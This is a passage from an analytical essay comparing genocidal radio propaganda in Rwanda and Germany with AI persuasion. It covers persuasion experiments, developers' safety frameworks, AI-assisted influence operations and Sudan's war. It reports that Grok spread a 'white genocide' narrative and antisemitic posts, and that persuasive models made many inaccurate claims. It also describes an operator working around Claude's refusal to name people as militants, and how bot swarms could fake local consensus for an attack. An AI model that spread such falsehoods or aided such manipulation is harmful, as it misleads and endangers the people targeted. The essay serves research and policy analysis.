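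| Armed groups ready to act | Yes | Yes | Fairly strong for Rwanda | Probably necessary at this scale |
| State backing and impunity | Yes | Yes | Moderate, mostly indirect | Probably necessary at this scale |
| War or upheaval | Yes | War from 1939 | Moderate, from many countries | Nearly necessary for mass killing |
| Earlier hostility | Yes, but uneven | Yes, but uneven | Fairly strong for Germany | Some probably necessary, more is aggravating |
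| Compulsory labour and meetings | Yes | Not in this form | Moderate, from one team | Aggravating |
| Low education | Yes | No | Weak | Aggravating |

Armed groups and state backing are the conditions most likely to be necessary for killing on the scale of Rwanda. Broadcasters could encourage people, but someone had to block the roads, organise the searches and make sure nobody punished the killers. A rebel movement or a local authority might do this in place of a national government. The attacks in Nigeria and Paraguay show that private groups can kill members of a minority without official help, so the claim covers only large-scale killing that many ordinary people join.

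Harff's 91 upheavals that did not lead to mass murder would be a good test of these judgements. Researchers could record which of the countries involved had stations that called for violence, who controlled those stations, what other news people could get, and whether armed groups were ready to act. If several countries had a popular station like RTLM but no armed groups ready to act, and little killing followed, the case that propaganda depends on organised force would be much stronger.

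## What do experiments on AI persuasion measure, and what do they miss?

Experiments on AI persuasion usually measure how much one conversation changes a paid participant's opinion. In text conversations, current AI systems change opinions more than skilled human persuaders do, and they can also get people to sign petitions or give money. But these results can't be used to estimate how many people an AI system could draw into violence, because the experiments leave out the neighbours, armed groups and state backing that mattered in Rwanda.

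### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's position, across versions of the experiment, than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points.

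The models persuaded best when they supplied a lot of information. Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model personal details about the participant added less than half a point on average, which lends little support to the common fear of messages tailored to each person's weaknesses.

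Nearly 30 percent of the factual claims made by the most persuasive versions of the models were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. However, telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may just be a by-product of making so many claims. RTLM's most common inflammatory statements were also alleged facts about atrocities and conspiracies.

Small models can also be persuasive. The researchers took a small model that anyone can download and added a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o.

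In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might be different in a real campaign, since the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

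### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with competitive debaters and with canvassers from a professional fundraising firm, all of whom had strong reasons to do well. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped to choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

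| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to the length and speed of a debater's. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can deliver in writing. It might not carry over to radio, where an artificial voice would have to speak at about the same speed as a human announcer.

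*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence that language models and people differ in persuasiveness overall. This conflicts less with the newer trials than it seems to, since results varied widely among the studies it combined, possibly because only some of them used conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a message it had written.

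### Petitions and donations

Two recent studies also measured what people did. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

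Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, those that changed opinions more did not tend to produce more petition signatures (the correlation between the two effects was 0.05). Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already had.

Anyone worried about violence should therefore pay particular attention to people who already sympathise with it but have not acted. A conversation can move them to act without changing their opinions much, so an experiment that measures only opinions could miss the effect. The German and Ukrainian studies similarly found that hostile or partisan media had the most influence where people already leaned towards the message.

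In one trial from the 2026 comparison with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Both studies used paid volunteers, so neither is a field trial.

### What the experiments leave out

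The usual trial differs from the Rwandan case in almost every respect that the historical research suggests was important.

| | Usual AI trial | RTLM in Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | One paid volunteer at a time | Neighbours, who often listened together |
| Duration | One conversation of 7 to 14 minutes | A year of programmes |
| Source | A stranger or a chatbot | The country's most popular station |
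| Pressure | None | Armed groups that punished refusal and protected killers |
| Outcome | A rating, a signature or a gift of up to £1 | Participation in attacks |
| People counted | Those who had the conversation | Also people in neighbouring villages |

Participants in a trial don't know what the others have heard. RTLM may have worked partly by making men expect one another to join in, as in the hypothetical village of 100 men. An experiment that tests people separately would miss that kind of effect.

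Trials also don't track what participants pass on to other people, so they would miss spillovers like those in Rwanda. If an AI system persuaded a militia leader who then recruited fifty men, a trial would count only the change in the leader's opinion.

No ethics committee would let researchers threaten participants or promise them protection for a crime. The experiments therefore can't show whether an AI system's message would have more effect if an army backed it, or whether the army could get the same result without the message.

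Repetition could matter too, since RTLM had months to influence its audience before the genocide. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Later conversations might do so, but they could also add little if the first had already used the best arguments.

These omissions mostly suggest that the trials could understate what AI might do in a country like Rwanda in 1994. But the outcome the trials measured suggests that they could overstate it. A participant who gives to Save the Children helps a stranger and loses a pound at most, and an argument that raises 21 pence could easily fail to make anyone kill a neighbour.

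### What the experiments may overstate

The trials guarantee attention that a real propagandist would have to win. In the 2026 comparison with experts, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and all participants had agreed to take part for pay. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that people who would never volunteer for such a conversation may react differently.

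The radio studies avoid this problem because their estimates include people who never tuned in. Suppose an AI system offered a political conversation to everyone in a town and one person in twenty accepted. If it moved those people by 12.9 points, the town's average would rise by only about 0.6 points. RTLM used music and jokes to bring people back every day, and an AI system would also need to give people a reason to keep talking to it.

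The effects also fade. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer statistically detectable. About four and a half months after the donation trial, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

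The fading of a message's persuasive effect is less of an obstacle for someone who can choose when people hear the message. RTLM broadcast during the killing, so its listeners could act within hours of hearing it.

### Why an average shift doesn't give a number of attackers

A shift of 12.9 points on a rating scale does not mean that 12.9 percent of people changed sides, and it says even less about how many would do something extreme. Suppose that 1,000 people rate from 0 to 100 how justified an attack on a minority would be, and that everyone who reaches 90 takes part. At first nobody does. A conversation then raises the average rating by 10 points, which could happen in several ways:

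| Change in ratings | Average rise | New attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone rises by 10, and nobody started above 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Everyone rises by 10, 20 people started at 85, and the rest at 70 or below | 10 | 20 |
| 200 people rise from 40 to 90, and the other 800 don't change | 10 | 200 |

The same average shift could mean no attackers or 200. The number depends on how many people were already close to acting and whether the conversation moved them, and we can't tell either from the average.

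Publishing every participant's rating would help only a little, because the cut-off of 90 is invented. None of the trials connects a score on an attitude scale with a willingness to kill, and the petition study shows that effects on opinions poorly predict effects on even a harmless action. The cut-off would also change with the situation. A man who scored 60 might join in if forty neighbours were going with soldiers to protect them, while a man who scored 95 might stay at home if he had to go alone.

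### How companies and regulators treat persuasion

Large AI developers publish frameworks that define which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need special safeguards, but they disagree about whether persuasion is one of those abilities.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion. A model would reach the top level, "Critical", if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three other areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because it doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company instead relies on its published rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations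 of misuse. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a forthcoming model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Fortune (2025) reported that the revision split safety experts, some of whom criticised the removal of persuasion. One critic, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI should at least have kept researching it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he also complained that other companies' frameworks left persuasion out. The Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did so at the time.

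Google moved in the opposite direction a few months later, in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Under version 3.1, published in April 2026, a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this version was still the newest in late September. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

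Google recommends protecting such a model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not taking the costlier measures it recommends for models that could automate AI research. It reasons that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society can defend itself. Google still tests for the risk, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation separately from weapons and cyberattacks.

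The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also covers harmful manipulation. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess this as one of four systemic risks.

OpenAI and Google disagree more about how to handle a risk that nobody can measure well than about how persuasion causes harm. OpenAI regulates how people use its models, while Google also tries to define a dangerous level of ability. The historical evidence partly supports both approaches. Broadcasts probably needed armed groups and official backing to contribute to killing on the scale of Rwanda, so who uses a persuasive system may matter more than how persuasive it is. But RTLM seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people into the violence.

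That evidence also raises doubts about both companies' reasoning. A system that can persuade almost anyone is far beyond anything in the historical record. RTLM and Nazi radio each changed what a minority of people did, so neither would have reached a threshold like OpenAI's old Critical level.

Google's confidence in society's defences is reasonable for a country with a free press and working courts, but not for one whose government organises the violence, as Rwanda's did.

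### What researchers could test without inciting anyone

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, and measures decisions with real stakes as well as beliefs. It also records how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which a measure of outcomes alone would miss. Some participants got material without any AI as a comparison, and everyone was debriefed afterwards (Google DeepMind, 2026). However, the experiments are limited to effects on individuals.

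Field trials with a beneficial aim could measure how much attention people choose to give. For example, a health service could offer randomly selected patients a conversation with an AI system about a vaccine, without paying them to take part, then check who gets vaccinated. The results would have to include patients who ignored the offer. Offering some patients one conversation and others one a month would also show whether repetition adds to the effect or only slows its decline.

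Researchers could study expectations about others by adapting the Mexican trial that broadcast a soap opera against domestic violence. An AI assistant could encourage people in randomly chosen communities to intervene when they see abuse. In half of these communities, researchers would tell everyone that their neighbours were using the same assistant. If people there intervened more often than in the other half, this shared knowledge would be a likely reason. Interviewing neighbours who never used the assistant would show whether its effects had spread to them.

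Researchers could use existing records to look for effects on actual violence. Müller and Schwarz used Facebook outages to study attacks on refugees, and outages of popular chatbots could be studied the same way. A fall in hate crime during these outages would suggest that chatbots contribute to it, though the outages might be too short and hate crimes too rare to show a small effect. Access to conversations is another obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 comparison with experts, doesn't share most of the transcripts, partly because others could use them to train more persuasive systems.

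The hardest effect to study is how AI persuasion influences dangerous decisions when someone with power backs the message. One ethical way to study this is through programmes that help fighters leave armed groups, like the "come home" broadcasts in central Africa. An AI system could answer fighters' questions about how to return, if the information was true and the route safe. Comparing places where the authorities keep their promises of safe return with places where fighters doubt those promises would help to show how much the messages achieve on their own.

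## Does AI reproduce the conditions under which broadcasts killed?

AI systems can easily imitate some of what made RTLM effective, such as a familiar voice or the impression that everyone nearby agrees, but they can't supply the armed groups and protection from punishment that probably made killing on Rwanda's scale possible. Researchers have found AI-written propaganda about current wars, including Sudan's, but they haven't shown that it led anyone to kill.

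| Condition in Rwanda or Germany | What AI can add | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| One source controls most news | One company can change a chatbot's answers for all its users | Many people in countries at risk are offline |
| Listeners trust the source | Imitations of trusted people and newsrooms | New fake outlets attract few readers |
| Everyone knows what others heard | Fake accounts that simulate agreement | People can ask their neighbours, and may suspect bots |
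| Force silences rivals | Surveillance and mass harassment | Someone has to make the arrests |
| Armed groups ready to act | Help with planning and paperwork | It provides no fighters |
| State backing and impunity | Forged orders and false promises | Only people in power can protect killers |
| War and earlier hostility | Messages that exploit them | Both usually exist before the messages |

### Who controls the channel?

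The company that runs a chatbot can change its answers to all users at once, even though each user gets a different answer instead of hearing the same programme, as radio listeners do. Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed this in 2025. In May its chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission. In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours.

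The May replies resembled RTLM's stories of atrocities and plots, but we don't know whether either incident changed anyone's beliefs. People noticed quickly because Grok was replying in public. A smaller bias in private conversations would be much harder to spot.

Governments can also influence chatbots they don't own. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in language models' training data. Further training on this material made some models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. A government that controls its country's press has an advantage because it decides much of what models can learn about the country.

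In the countries most at risk, however, many people can't use a chatbot. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 36 percent of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide. Radio was still the most common source of news in the 38 African countries that the polling network Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024 and 2025.

The people who are online include journalists, teachers, officials and religious leaders, who pass on what they read. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues think a false story could spread from a phone to a radio talk show and then by word of mouth, losing any sign that AI wrote it. A correction posted online might never reach the people who heard the story. RTLM's news also spread by word of mouth.

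AI propaganda may reach the most people through stations that already have an audience. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's model, Claude. Most of the content drew little or no genuine response. The widest reach came through state media, including FM radio.

In one of the nine operations, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that Russia's Wagner mercenary group had founded and funded. The operator also had Claude recommend which employees to dismiss and write contracts that required staff to be loyal to the president and to Russia. Most of the material that Anthropic sampled supported the government and Wagner, or attacked France and the opposition, and it sounded like the work of local journalists.

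Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. So the low reach of the others is only weak evidence of what similar operations could achieve if nobody stopped them.

### Trust in a hidden author

Radio Lengo Songo's listeners don't know that AI helped to write its programmes, so its influence depends on whether they trust the station. Surveys of whether people trust AI as a news source would therefore be of little use in judging that influence. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues also cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. Researchers detected no loss of credibility in a survey experiment.

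An operator can also use AI to exploit the trust people have in someone else. Anthropic describes people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group who had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that AI was involved. RTLM, by contrast, had to hire Noël Hitimana to benefit from his popularity.

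But producing a lot of material doesn't create trust. A French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 invented news websites, each made to look like an independent local newsroom. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. People had no reason to visit websites they had never heard of. RTLM, by contrast, had spent months building an audience before the genocide began.

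### Can AI make a crowd expect a crowd?

Private conversations with a chatbot create no common knowledge, but fake accounts might imitate it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, vary their wording while pursuing a shared goal, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Older bots mostly repeated one message, which made them easier to detect. The accounts in a swarm could pose as residents of one town and seem to reach the same opinion independently. People might mistake this for real agreement, because they often judge an opinion by how many of their peers share it.

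In the hypothetical village of 100 men, ten would attack alone and thirty would join if they expected 30 others to. Suppose 40 fake accounts in a local chat group announced that they would attack. If the thirty believed this, they would turn up and, with the first ten, form a real crowd as large as the fake one.

But the men in a real village know each other and could easily find out that the 40 don't exist. Fake participants would be more convincing in a city, or to men from several different places.

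The method also becomes less effective as more people learn about it. A man who suspects that the 40 are bots, or thinks the other men will suspect it, has less reason to expect others to join him. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues predict that people will trust online platforms less as they realise how much AI writes there. A genuine call to violence on the same platform would then also be less convincing. RTLM didn't have this problem, because listeners recognised the station and its presenters.

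Swarms of this kind are still mostly a prediction. In October 2026 Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of automation:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct many fake accounts, each with its own identity.
3. AI agents change their messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision.
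4. AI agents also revise their intermediate goals and divide up the work among themselves.

Most of Anthropic's nine cases seem to belong to the first two levels. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect people and AI to keep working together, because local operators supply cultural knowledge, real accounts and fluency in languages that models handle badly. Models perform worse in many African languages than in English, which makes their imitations of local people less convincing.

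AI can also imitate one person in authority instead of a crowd. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* describes automated calls to up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters, in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Someone could copy a mayor's voice in the same way and order men to gather at a roadblock. The real mayor might deny the order too late, or be unable to deny it at all if the phone network was down or he was dead.

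Even a perfect AI imitation of an official would only make a promise of protection from arrest sound real. Men who acted on it could still be arrested the next day, whereas RTLM's listeners could see that the authorities were letting killers go free.

### What armed groups can do with AI

AI provides no soldiers or militiamen, but governments and militias that have them can use it for more than propaganda. According to Anthropic, a consultant to Mali's national security authorities used Claude to design a system that could intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks and compile dossiers on targets. The consultant alone did work that would normally need a team of engineers, and the system could help security forces find the people they want to arrest.

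The operator in the Central African Republic tried something closer to the RTLM broadcasts that named victims. Anthropic says the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The operator also forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, and kept track of opposition politicians.

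RTLM's managers could have gotten around a refusal like this by hiring a willing announcer, as propagandists today can by switching to another model. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary computers wrote short political messages for invented personas. Someone who runs such a model at home doesn't need an account that a company could close.

Governments can also silence rivals without AI. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated deception, and the government then blocked access to Facebook. AI would have made the fake accounts cheaper to run, but it would not have given anyone the power to block a whole platform.

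### Propaganda in Sudan's war

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023. In late October 2025 the RSF captured El Fasher, in Darfur, after a long siege. British lawmakers heard that more than 60,000 people might have died in the massacre that followed. In February 2026 a United Nations mission concluded that the RSF's actions bore the "hallmarks of genocide".

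Jones (2026), in *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan*, analysed activity on X in the weeks after El Fasher fell. From 4 to 20 November, about 19,000 apparently automated accounts promoted one hashtag after another. Most of the hashtags blamed the army for famine and for continuing the war, and another announced "Life Returns to El Fasher". A year after the takeover, Radio Dabanga's *Sudan war* (2026) reported that satellite images analysed at Yale University showed almost no civilian life in the city.

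Posts with these hashtags appeared on users' screens more than 91 million times. That number doesn't show how many different people saw them or whether anyone believed them. Jones identified the bots by signs such as unusual posting rates, recent creation dates and usernames full of digits, so he may have counted some real users as bots. He focused on networks that supported the RSF and says the army's side also spreads disinformation.

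The campaign started after the massacre and so can't have caused it. Jones thinks such campaigns are dangerous because they confuse outsiders about who is responsible and weaken pressure to protect civilians. Rai and colleagues suggested that Nazi propaganda may have affected the German public in a similar way.

Simple automation could have run much of this campaign. Jones found clearer signs of generative AI in a separate network of about 50 accounts, which praised the United Arab Emirates and attacked Sudan's army in Arabic and English replies to journalists, activists and ordinary users. Over three months the network posted about 30 times a day, and its posts drew about 137,000 views, or roughly 50 each. Many real users accused the accounts of being bots.

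Anthropic found another operation concerned with Sudan and links it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, impersonated a Swiss organisation to publish human rights reports, and compiled dossiers on United Nations experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. Like the El Fasher hashtags, this operation seems to have largely targeted people who might hold someone responsible for the violence.

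Rumours inside Sudan may have done more immediate harm. Pan-African News Wire's *Disinformation and Deepfakes Emerge as Silent Killers in Sudan’s Digital War* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people fled parts of Khartoum North and Omdurman in one night in May 2023, after coordinated rumours spread. No attack came, and looters emptied their homes. Elsewhere, WhatsApp groups spread fake recordings of explosions and of women crying for help. One man fled the capital with his diabetic mother after reading a false warning on Facebook. Robbers took her medical supplies on the way, and she later died.

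Although these accounts don't establish that AI produced the warnings or recordings, they suggest that false news can have serious effects without a trusted station or an armed group behind it, if it only has to make people flee. A family can leave without waiting for its neighbours, and nobody will punish it for leaving, while most people need much more reassurance before they take part in a killing.

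AI has also made it easier to dismiss real evidence. A pro-army commentator told viewers that a video of the RSF's commander showed either an AI-generated figure or a body double. People who commit atrocities could dismiss genuine footage of their crimes in the same way.

Selma El Obeid finds that the army and the RSF no longer fully control the flow of information in Sudan, according to a summary of her paper in Pan-African News Wire's *Sudan's Online Propaganda Battlefield* (2026). She also concludes that propaganda has prolonged the war. That is plausible, but the summary includes no estimate of how long the war would have lasted without it.

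Jones accepts that the effects of disinformation are hard to demonstrate, especially where reliable opinion polls are scarce. Comparing periods with and without internet outages, as Müller and Schwarz did in Germany, would be difficult in Sudan because armies may cut communications where they are about to fight. Violence during an outage could then result more from the fighting than from the loss of news.

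### Will AI remove the old limits?

People who fear AI propaganda can point to how much one person can now produce. RTLM needed transmitters and a staff of announcers, and could broadcast only one programme at a time. Anthropic found that a single operator in Bangladesh had used Claude to write at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in Bengali, and had turned them into videos for rural viewers with limited literacy. A better-funded group could do this in dozens of languages and adjust the stories to whatever drew a response.

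Such a group might not need a large audience either. Rogall estimates that each militiaman in Rwanda drew in about seven civilians. If each local leader the group won over did the same, a few hundred leaders would add thousands of participants, even if everyone else ignored the messages. The group could also concentrate on existing sympathisers, the people AI most often persuaded to sign petitions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

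Sceptics answer that a shortage of propaganda was never the main limit. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on the elections of 2023 and 2024, and that other factors, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more. Tech Policy Press reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results.

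On this view, demand, attention and institutions limit the effect of false stories. People could already find more of them than they had time to read, so adding more changes little. Russia's Internet Research Agency faced the same limits on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, who are much more worried about AI than Simon and Altay, note that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its posts. Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

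The evidence from elections is less reassuring for a country close to mass violence. Rival parties and journalists could answer a lie in most of those campaigns, but Rwanda's extremists murdered many of the people who might have answered theirs. Propaganda that sways only a few thousand people will also rarely change a national election, but it could do terrible harm if it leads them to kill.

The sceptics' argument about attention is stronger. In Anthropic's cases, material reached the most people when a broadcaster with an existing audience carried it, while the invented news websites reached hardly anyone. AI is therefore more likely to help an armed group that already has a popular station than to help someone without an audience persuade a peaceful population to commit murder.

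The benefit could be small even for that armed group, since RTLM seems to have had little trouble filling its airtime without AI. AI would help more if the group wanted to reach people in languages its own members didn't speak, or to answer thousands of hesitant supporters individually.

### Correcting rumours

AI might also help people check a rumour before they act on it. A family that heard that a militia was approaching could ask a chatbot whether anyone had confirmed the report.

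But the chatbot would need reliable information, and in a war nobody may have checked the road. Wrongly telling a family it is safe to stay could be as deadly as a false alarm. Jones cites a study by the CDAC Network, an aid organisation, which found that volunteers, teachers, religious leaders and citizen journalists verify much of the news in Sudanese communities, often during communications blackouts. AI could translate their findings and help local stations broadcast them to people who are offline.

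Using friendly swarms to counter hostile ones is less promising. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that people with good intentions can't ethically use deception or impersonation, and that platforms often reward outrage and fear. They would rather have platforms search continuously for suspicious coordination and let users hide posts that probably come from a swarm.

Tools for detecting fake accounts and hate speech may work worst where the danger is greatest. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn that systems with little training in a local language can misclassify real people as fake accounts and miss coded hate speech. RTLM's announcers used "work" to mean killing, and a filter that wasn't trained to detect that usage would have missed many of their calls to kill.
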